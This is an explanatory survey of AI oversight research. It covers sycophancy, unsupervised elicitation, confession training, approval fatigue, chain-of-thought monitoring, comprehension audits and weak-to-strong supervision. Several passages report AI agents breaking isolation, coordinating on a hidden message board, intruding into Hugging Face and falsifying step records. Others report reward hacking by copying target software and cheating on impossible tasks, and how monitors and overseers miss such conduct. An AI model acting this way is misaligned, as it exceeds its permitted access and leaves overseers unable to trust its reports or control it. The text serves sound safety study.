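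Making a model stand its ground does not by itself make it honest, because an honest model also accepts valid corrections. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user disputes every answer, offering the right one where the model was wrong and a wrong one where it was right. A model that always gives in ends with 20 correct answers. One that never gives in stays at 80 and would score very well on a test that only counted how often models gave in, but an honest and capable model could reach 100 by accepting only the right corrections. The title of *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes the danger of training only for firmness. SycoBench-600, a benchmark published the same year, measures both how sycophantic models are and how selectively they accept corrections.

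### Looking for consistency inside the network

If the overseer's labels cause the trouble, researchers could try to do without them. In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed a method called contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which looks for a signal of truth in a model's internal activity. For each claim, they gave the model two versions of a prompt, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". They then trained a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the network's activity and gives each version a probability of being true. The probe never sees a correct answer. Its training minimizes

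$$\big[p_{\text{yes}} - (1 - p_{\text{no}})\big]^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}},\, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

The first term penalizes contradictions, because the probabilities of a claim and its denial should add up to 1. The second penalizes uncertainty. A probe that gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.1 to its denial has a total penalty of 0.01. The penalty is 0.25 if it gives 0.5 to both, and 1.45 if it gives 0.9 to both.

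A probe for the overseer's beliefs would also score 0.01, the same as a probe for the truth, because an overseer who wrongly believes that the diamond is safe also disbelieves that it is gone. Christiano and colleagues had already considered penalizing a reporter for inconsistent answers across many situations, and objected that a dishonest reporter could learn to look consistent. They left open the possibility that keeping up a false but consistent story would take so much computation that honesty would be easier to learn.

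CCS did better than simply asking the model on ten standard datasets. But Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can detect other features instead, such as whether a character in the prompt agrees with a claim. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods in the same way. They took school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a note to one of the two, chosen at random, saying that a character agreed with it. The note lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

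The methods therefore had the most trouble with somebody's opinion, the feature that matters most here. In another test, the researchers asked which of a set of political statements were factually correct. Almost every method's predictions matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The study used Llama 3.1 models from 2024 with no post-training, and some of its datasets were artificial. But Canavan and colleagues could see these failures only because they had the correct answers. An overseer who needed these methods would not have those answers, and would see only confident, consistent predictions.

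### Labels from the model itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a whole dataset for itself. (Jiaxin Wen also led the 2024 study of reviewers whom trained models misled.) Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives each possible set of labels D a score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labels}) - (\text{number of contradictions})$$

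Here y_i is the label on example x_i, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all follow a single concept. For example, labeling "honesty is more harmless than lying" true and "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on tests" false is not contradictory, but it makes each label hard to predict from the other. Labeling both true fits the model's concept of harmlessness. ICM starts with a few random labels, usually about eight, then adds and revises labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score.

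The researchers then trained models on the finished labels:

| Task | CCS probe | ICM labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

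The reference labels were correct answers, except for helpfulness, where crowdworkers supplied the labels. Wen and colleagues found the results suspiciously good and checked that the correct labels had not leaked into training. One of them reproduced the findings with a different model and separate code.

Two of these tasks help distinguish the two reporters. A reporter that repeated popular beliefs would do badly on questions built around common misconceptions, so the score of 90.9% is evidence that the model's labels followed something more accurate than popular belief. They could still have followed the beliefs of a well-read fact-checker, who would give the same answers. The blog posts are stronger evidence because people were right only about 60% of the time on that task. A system that simulated them should have scored about the same, but the model scored nearly 80%.

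The method did succeed in going beyond the overseer, but in a case where nothing had trained the model to please her. It also depends on the right concept already being prominent in the model. When the researchers privately decided that the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. *Truth* is a far more natural concept than that, but so is *what experts would say*, and on questions beyond any expert the two differ and the score favors neither. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical analysis of such methods, finds that they succeed when the pretrained model's expectations already closely approximate the process that generated the data. It is hard to know in advance whether that holds for a question nobody can answer.

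Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model judged the comparison, so the result shows that ICM can replace a lot of human labeling, but not that it finds truths people would miss. The researchers say that people would still have to check whether the model understood its instructions as intended.

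### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty directly. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model, to follow its answer with a confession. There the model reports whether it kept to the letter and spirit of its instructions, and whether it cut corners or exploited a flaw in the task. OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty, regardless of how good the answer was, as eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* explains. A model that cheated therefore gains nothing by hiding it. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used this training 25% of the time and ordinary task training the rest.

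OpenAI reports that the confessions were very likely to be accurate, and that most errors came from honest confusion rather than an attempt to mislead. This is useful evidence about misconduct the researchers could identify, since they had to know what the model had done to tell whether its confession was accurate.

But something has to judge whether a confession is honest, and that judge can have gaps too. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 20 of 100 answers, and the judge can detect 15 of these violations unaided. A model that confesses only to those 15 gets full marks, but one that confesses to all 20 gets them only if the judge can confirm the other five once they are pointed out. Otherwise the judge may mark those five true confessions as false, and training would then favor the model that admits only what the judge would have found.

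Confessions are therefore most promising where the overseer is short of time. She may never have read line 8,000 of a program, but if the model admits to faking a result there, she can check. If she would not recognize the violation even when shown it, scoring the model for honesty again rewards it for telling her what she would believe.

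## Overseeing agents that act faster and longer than anyone can follow

Someone can check a proof or a program before using it, but when an AI agent runs commands, edits files or sends messages, those actions may take effect before anyone checks them.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to cut her company's data-storage bill. The agent works through the night, takes 4,000 steps that she never sees, and reports in the morning that the bill will fall by 30%. She checks the figure, finds it correct and approves the work. But the agent achieved part of the saving by deleting backups that the company will need only when a server fails, perhaps next year. She won't discover the harm until then, because she checked the result but not the steps that produced it.

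Most agent runs are still much shorter than this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped. But the longest runs were growing quickly. By January 2026, one run in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from 25 minutes the previous autumn. In July, agents in an OpenAI evaluation ran for days.

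### Judging results and judging steps

An overseer can score an agent's result (outcome supervision) or the steps it took (step or process supervision). Outcome supervision takes less work and lets the system find methods nobody has thought of, as AlphaGo Zero did. But it rewards any method that produces a passing result. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent whose training task was to recreate a piece of software. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it and received a high reward.

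Outcome supervision works especially badly on tasks that have no honest solution. Suppose an agent earns 1 if it cheats successfully and 0 if it fails or stops. If cheating succeeds one time in fifty, it earns 0.02 on average, so training favors it over admitting that the task is impossible. OpenAI now more widely uses graders that score how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. They can reward an agent for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

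Judging each step separately can miss harm that comes from combining them. An agent may be allowed to read the salary file, write reports and post them on the company's internal site. Each step looks fine alone, but together they can expose everyone's salary. Step supervision also rewards whatever the overseer recognizes as sensible, so it can discourage an unfamiliar method that is better than hers.

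An agent also takes far more steps than it produces results. If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, a run of 2,000 steps with one harmful step produces about 20 false alarms. Even if the check also catches the harmful step, the overseer has about 21 alarms to investigate, and she may well stop taking them seriously before she reaches the real one.

### How approval becomes a habit

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". According to the summary in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skills and awareness they need to take over. They are then least prepared for the rare emergencies when they are most needed.

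This gets worse as agents become more reliable, because overseers get less practice at spotting bad actions. Suppose an overseer checks 100 actions a day. If one action in ten is bad, she finds about ten a day and stays in practice. If one in 10,000 is bad, she sees one every hundred days on average, after approving thousands of harmless actions in a row.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to take an action. Most of the actions were probably safe, so even perfectly attentive users would have approved nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. To find out whether users are paying attention or approving out of habit, someone has to plant a request that ought to be refused and see whether they refuse it.

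Anthropic evaluated 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify letting the classifier replace most requests for approval, a change that became the default for many users in August. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. And people who click quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner, so part of the decline could reflect who was still clicking rather than fatigue. Still, a reviewer who stops about one dangerous command in seven is a weak safeguard.

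Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and a model graded the harm.

People seem to think harder about larger decisions. When Claude Code presented a plan instead of a single action, users rejected it 39% of the time. Some of them may have wanted something different, so this rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they caught. Asking users to approve plans also means asking them less often, but each approval covers more steps.

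In Anthropic's earlier study, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% among people with 750 sessions behind them. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns instead of 5%. They seem to still pay attention, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. This works for problems a person can see, such as an agent that has misunderstood the task or got stuck, but the manager in the storage example would have had no reason to interrupt.

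Inside Anthropic, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A better agent would lead to fewer interventions, but so would a less attentive overseer, and the count alone cannot distinguish the two.

### Losing the skill to check

Unlike fatigue, a loss of skill may not pass after a rest. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield review some of the evidence in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). In randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average they were not significantly faster. The experiments tested people learning something new, so they are weaker evidence on whether experts forget what they already know. Still,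 Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Mitchell and colleagues argue that poor oversight can also feed back into training. A tired user approves confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so a system trained on her approvals will produce more of them, which makes her less likely to look closely. Training would then reinforce behavior that weakens oversight, even though no one intended it. This loop is still a prediction, but each part resembles something researchers have seen, such as users' preference for sycophantic answers.

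Mitchell and colleagues propose that overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's, take enforced breaks and regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to check whether an overseer is still paying attention, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Planted errors only test for mistakes that the person planting them understands, so they can't measure how an overseer would do on mistakes nobody knows how to recognize.

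One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorize while a long plan is under way. They concede that users may dislike systems that slow them down, and that measuring overseers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

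### When an agent should ask

If attention is scarce, an agent should ask for it only where it helps. In a simple model, the value of asking is

$$\text{value of asking} = p \times q \times L - c$$

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, q the chance that the overseer would catch the harm, L the size of the loss and c the cost of interrupting her. With invented values of p = 1%, L = 1,000 and c = 1, asking is worth 4 if she catches half of all harmful actions. If fatigue has reduced her to catching 5%, the same question is worth −0.5. Each unnecessary question therefore also makes the necessary ones less useful.

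Overman and Bayati (2025) study a fuller version of this problem in *The Oversight Game*. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks the person, while the person either trusts the agent or checks on it. She can change the action only if the agent asks and she is checking. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the two players' rewards, the person is no worse off whenever the agent gains by acting more independently.

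Designers would have to build those conditions into the system. In one version, the agent and the person share a reward that penalizes safety violations, so something must be able to recognize a violation when it happens. This is hard if the agent deletes backups that nobody will miss for a year. In the main experiment, language models played both the agent and the person, so the results don't show how the method would work with a tired person.

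### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an evaluation of their ability to exploit software weaknesses. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

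OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and OpenAI's own account give the following sequence:

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a message board and reached the internet without permission | One internal team saw instances of both |
| 27 June | Moved through the network with the help of the board | Staff traced an alert to the agents but let the evaluation continue |
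| 4–8 July | Caused an outage, then set up a new board after repairs | Those leading the response did not know about the original board |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | No alarm led them to the attack |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led to an investigation, which linked the agents to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

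Part of this was a failure of containment. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they found flaws in the systems that kept them apart. Even an overseer who followed every step could not have secured those systems just by watching.

Oversight failed in that people could have stopped the agents earlier but didn't. They had seen several warning signs, but one team's observations did not reach the people who later had to decide what to do. The automatic monitors that OpenAI used elsewhere to read agents' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI has since set clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

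The evaluation's scores would not have revealed the attack either. Many agents had found the correct answer by a shortcut days earlier, and OpenAI says that nothing they did afterwards improved their scores. They carried on because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found the answer, but it checked only the answer itself.

This mistaken belief gave the agents a reason to falsify the record of their steps, which step supervision relies on. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found that the agents had succeeded in at least a few places. All the cases it saw were small experiments, and it found no sign that an agent had used the technique to hide something larger. But a developer who wants to judge an agent's steps needs a record that the agent cannot change.

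Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of the behavior. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents also had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, so the incident isn't a good guide to how often customers' agents behave this way.

Overseers can take much longer to find out. In June 2026, AI agents accessed a portal belonging to Services Australia, the government agency that handles welfare payments. Their overseers learned of it only in August, so a count of known incidents in July would have missed it.

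### Reading what agents write to themselves

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers can have another AI system read it and alert a person if something looks wrong. The reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out and show whether a strange action was a mistake or deliberate. During the July attack, one agent noted that the group's actions were "arguably unauthorized" and then reasoned that it still had a goal to reach. Others wrote that the activity was unethical and refused to join.

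OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about it. But the claim is about the system as of late August, after investigators had used the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior. It doesn't show that the monitors would do as well on a kind of misbehavior nobody has seen. METR did not check the claim, because safeguards were outside the scope of its investigation.

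OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship since September, the rule also covers all other tool use. That fixes the gap in coverage, but a monitor is useful only if the reasoning it reads is informative. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect what had driven its actions. Developers could also accidentally make the reasoning less informative. If they penalized a model whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning, the model might learn to stop writing down bad intentions while still acting on them.

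Even honest reasoning can be too long to read. Three investigators had six days for METR's investigation, which involved about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens (roughly 750,000 words), and more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts of that length.

The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made its behavior seem more innocent. METR could not rule out deliberate deception, because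 the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators still thought they had learned far more than they could have without the agents' help.

### Making researchers explain their own work

If a company uses agents to build its next AI system, reading the agents' reasoning doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the result. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed testing that understanding with comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent experts. They argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

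Their evidence comes from open-source AI projects, where reviewers wrote fewer comments per line after AI tools became common. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for changes with no detectable AI use. But the share of the latter that had at least one human review stayed at about 80%, so counting reviews alone would have missed the decline. Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less understanding, which is why Bodkin and colleagues want to question people instead of relying on such figures.

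An auditor would choose a meaningful piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and examine it in advance. The people responsible would get short notice of a meeting lasting perhaps 90 minutes. They could use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions. They would need to understand three things thoroughly:

- how the work is designed,
- how the software behaves, including how it can fail,
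- how and why they made the main decisions.

The team would need only to know the findings and the analysis of results well. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows. No one person would need to know everything, but somebody on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. The auditors would try to establish what the team understood when it approved the work, so studying afterwards should not count.

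A team could pass, pass on condition that it fixes a smaller gap, or fail. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release, internal or external, of any system that depends on the work until the team had shown that it understood the work. After repeated failures, a unit could lose its authority to release anything, and the company could have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals would not face discipline, because people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to hide what they didn't know.

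Auditing everything would bring back the original shortage of time, so the auditors would take samples. If a fraction f of all work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. This assumes that auditors recognize every failure they encounter. If they recognized only half, they would need 35 audits instead of 17 at the 25% rate.

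No AI company has tried any of this. Bodkin and colleagues describe the grading standards as immature, and the two worked examples in their paper are fictional. They suggest a three-month pilot with two full-time auditors and at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours from the auditors and 150 from the company. It would test whether auditors agree with each other at least 90% of the time and whether the process is affordable. If the auditors found no gaps, no one could tell whether the researchers understood their work or the audits were too easy. The pilot would also leave the proposal's most contentious part untested, because the company would not have to stop anything after a failure.

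Companies under competitive pressure might weaken the rules, and auditors who depend on a company for access or income might hesitate to fail it. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has promised to let the evaluators test what its staff understand.

A team that passes may still have approved bad work, since people can understand a design and miss its flaw. The team may also have learned about the work mainly from the agent that did it. Auditors who have examined the work themselves could catch some false explanations from the agent, but only where they understand the work better than the team does.

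## Testing the problem with weak models that supervise strong ones

Nobody can directly measure how well people would supervise a system that outperforms everyone, because nobody would have the correct answers to grade it against. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., December 2023), OpenAI's Superalignment team used a small language model to stand in for the human overseer and a much larger one to stand in for the superhuman system. The researchers used questions with known answers, so they could measure how much the larger model lost by learning from the smaller one. This is close to Cotra's sandwiching, except that a model takes the place of the less expert people.

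The experiment tests whether a trained system can turn out better than its flawed training objective, which the four-step argument leaves open. Burns and colleagues had some reason to hope so, because a large pretrained model has already learned a lot about science, ethics and code. If it can write complicated software, it probably has some grasp of whether that software does what the user asked. The supervisor might then only need to show it which question to answer, which even a supervisor that is often wrong could do. But training rewards the larger model for matching the supervisor's labels, including the mistaken ones, so it may just learn to predict those labels, as a human simulator would.

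### Three training runs

For each task, the researchers trained three models:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to half of the questions, then had it answer the other half. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. They trained a large model on the weak supervisor's answers. This model is the strong student.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Its score is the ceiling.

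Weak-to-strong generalization means that the student does better than the supervisor whose labels trained it. The researchers measured it by the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 percentage points, so its PGR is 0.6. A student that copied every one of its supervisor's answers would score 0, and one that did worse would score below 0.

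A student with a PGR of 1 can still make mistakes. In the example, it would get one question in five wrong. PGR is also unreliable when the gap is narrow. If the supervisor scored 78% and the ceiling model 80%, a one-point change in the student's score due to chance would change PGR by 0.5.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family. They shared a general design and pretraining data, and had not yet been trained as assistants. The largest was GPT-4 itself, OpenAI's best model at the time. The supervisors used between a ten-millionth and a tenth of its computing power. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor was a small member of this family, not GPT-2 from 2019. The researchers set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while they developed their methods, which makes it less likely that they tuned the methods to the test.

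### Language, chess and human preferences

With plain training on the weak labels, students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different margins:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | As the student grew |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | about half when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 | rose |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some narrow gaps | fell |
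| Reward modeling | about 10%, almost never above 20% | stayed low |

The language tasks came from standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a text. The researchers turned them all into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. About half of the right answers were "yes", so guessing would score about 50%. Even when the supervisor was far smaller than the student, the student typically recovered more than 20% of the gap.

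In chess puzzles, the model had to produce the best next move. Some students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors did worse than the same models without any training on puzzles. The pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, so the large models already had some ability to choose good moves, and the supervisors' labels apparently reduced it.

For reward modeling, the models learned to predict which of two ChatGPT answers human raters had preferred. This task is the closest to ordinary post-training, so the poor result matters more than its share of the experiment suggests. However, the labels treated as correct are the raters' preferences, and raters can be wrong. The result shows how poorly a small model's labels substitute for human ones, but the experiment didn't test whether the human labels were accurate.

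In 2023, Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF without improvements "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models. In the 2024 conference version, they wrote "may scale poorly", which fits the evidence better because they had tested only one set of preference data and had not used any of the reward models to train an assistant.

### Letting the student disagree

Plain training penalizes a student for disagreeing with its supervisor even when the student is right. To counter this, the researchers mixed the student's own opinion into each label:

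$$\text{target} = (1 - \alpha) \times \text{weak label} + \alpha \times \text{student's rounded answer}$$

The weak label is the supervisor's probability that the answer is "yes". The student's answer is its own probability rounded to 0 or 1, and α is the weight that answer receives in the target. Training moves the student's probability towards the target. This is called a confidence loss (a "loss" is the penalty that training is designed to reduce) because it rewards the student for being confident in its current answer.

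Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8 (both figures are invented). Plain training would pull the student towards 0.3. If the student's 0.8 rounds to 1 and α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student's probability barely changes. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65.

The weight α started at zero and rose over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learned mainly from the supervisor at first, which gave it a chance to pick up the task. The researchers also set the cutoff for rounding so that half of the student's answers in each batch counted as "yes". This relies on half of the correct answers being "yes", and it's practical only for questions with a few possible answers.

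The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor, a GPT-2-level model, supervised the largest student, GPT-4. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, places the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The confidence loss made small students slightly worse than plain training did. It also sometimes hurt performance when the student was only a little stronger than its supervisor, or on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. OpenAI acknowledged that it failed on the ChatGPT preference data too. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI later repeated the language experiment with much smaller open models. Students beat their supervisors on all 21 usable datasets, but the evidence that the confidence loss helped was weak.

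The confidence loss favors the student's answers over the supervisor's, so it helps only if the student is usually right when they disagree. GPT-4 usually was on these language tasks. If a student were confidently wrong, the loss would reinforce its mistake, and a supervisor who couldn't judge the answers wouldn't notice.

### Smaller steps and easier questions

Another method, bootstrapping, uses models of intermediate size. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, until the chain reaches the largest model.

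In an invented example, four chess models of increasing size would solve 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of puzzles if they trained on correct moves. If the smallest supervises the largest directly, and the largest recovers 10% of the gap between the supervisor's score and what it would score with correct training, it solves 26%. If each model instead supervises the next largest, and each student recovers 40% of its smaller gap, the students solve about 28%, 41% and 56%.

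Burns and colleagues tried this on chess, with two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles for each step. With direct supervision, accuracy leveled off as the gap widened, but with bootstrapping it kept rising. The method gave only small gains on the language tasks in early experiments, and none on reward modeling. The researchers argue that bootstrapping helps when narrow gaps are easier to cross than wide ones, which was true in chess but not in the other two settings.

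Reward modeling worked better when the models first learned to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, ignoring the ratings. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, possibly because comparing answers then became a more familiar task. But people or stronger models had written some of the answers in those conversations, so the student may have learned from sources better than its supervisor.

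An overseer could also label only what she is sure of, as Ansh Radhakrishnan suggested. The researchers tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were only about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

A more generous test on chess gave models correct answers, but only to easy puzzles. The models improved overall, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before this training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, however, large models often did well after training on easy examples. Reliable labels on easy cases are therefore enough for some tasks but not others, and this experiment does not show how to predict which tasks they are enough for.

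Despite continued work on the problem, *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between models trained by weak supervisors and models trained on correct answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that earlier methods reached a PGR of at most 0.23 on chat preferences after a week of tuning by hand, while AI agents found a method that reached 0.97. However, another method the agents found brought no measurable gain on a production model.

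### What the students copied

With unlimited data and training, a student that fits its labels perfectly would reproduce its supervisor and end with a PGR of zero. The real students had limited data, but some still moved toward copying their supervisors. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had seen all the training data once. The student was learning the supervisor's systematic errors rather than memorizing examples, since it had seen each example at most once.

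When the researchers used the correct answers to choose when to stop training, PGR rose by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks. A real overseer does not have those answers and could only check the student against her own labels, which lost about 10 of those 15 points. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that newer models also overfit to wrong labels in mathematics.

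Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they copied some mistakes. Take the invented example again, with a supervisor that scores 60 out of 100 and a student that scores 72. If the two agree on 76 yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic shows what happened:

| | Student agrees | Student disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right (60) | 54 | 6 |
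| Supervisor wrong (40) | 22 | 18 |

The student corrected 18 mistakes and copied 22. It also got wrong 6 questions that its supervisor had answered correctly. The confidence loss improved the real students mostly by making them copy fewer mistakes.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. This was the most surprising result, because a larger network can fit more complicated patterns and so should have been better at reproducing another model's mistakes.

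EleutherAI's explanation resembles the earlier use of Bayes' rule to compare a direct translator with a human simulator. Although the labels fit the supervisor's habits better than the truth, a pretrained student may start with a strong prior towards the truth, which limited training may not overcome. The large student model has probably learned the correct concept well, whereas the small supervisor's mistakes are unfamiliar and hard to predict. If this explanation is right, the result depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes as well as the number.

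Burns and colleagues checked this with artificial supervisors. In one test, both supervisor and student were simple classifiers that took another model's internal activity as input. The supervisor could use only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its predictions exactly, and it hardly improved on them. When the researchers instead used labels that were just as inaccurate but had random errors, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

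### When imitation is easy

Burns and colleagues named two main differences between their experiment and the real problem. One is that a future system will probably be much better at predicting its human overseers than GPT-4 was at predicting its supervisor, a small language model. GPT-4 had read an enormous amount of human writing but had little practice at predicting a small model's answers. Burns and colleagues said this difference could make their results look too good.

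"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports an extreme case in which every question included a sentence giving the supervisor's verdict, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could match the supervisor's label by repeating the verdict. With plain training, average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to about 0.05, although a few tasks still showed real gains.

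This is probably the paper's most worrying result. The labels were no less accurate than before, but the student stopped using what it knew because copying had become easier. Human overseers rarely write their verdict into the question, but a system that knows people well may be able to infer it. Real systems would likely fall between the two versions of the experiment, and they could move towards the worse one as they get better at predicting people.

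### Answers already in the training data

The second difference is in the student's pretraining data. GPT-4's data very likely included simple science questions like those in the tests in some form, often with good answers from people. The weak labels then had to bring out something people had already demonstrated in the data. Superhuman knowledge would not be in anyone's writing. A system might acquire it through reinforcement learning, for example, and human labels might not bring it out as easily.

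To test whether the effect depends on such exposure, the researchers ran an experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were built on networks trained only on unlabeled images.

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gap | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| Larger gap | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

So a student can outperform its supervisor on a task without having seen any worked examples in pretraining. This is good evidence that the language results didn't come just from recalling answers. But people had invented the categories, such as kinds of animals and objects, and could easily recognize them, so the experiment can't show whether labels would bring out a concept that no person has.

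### From a small model to a human overseer

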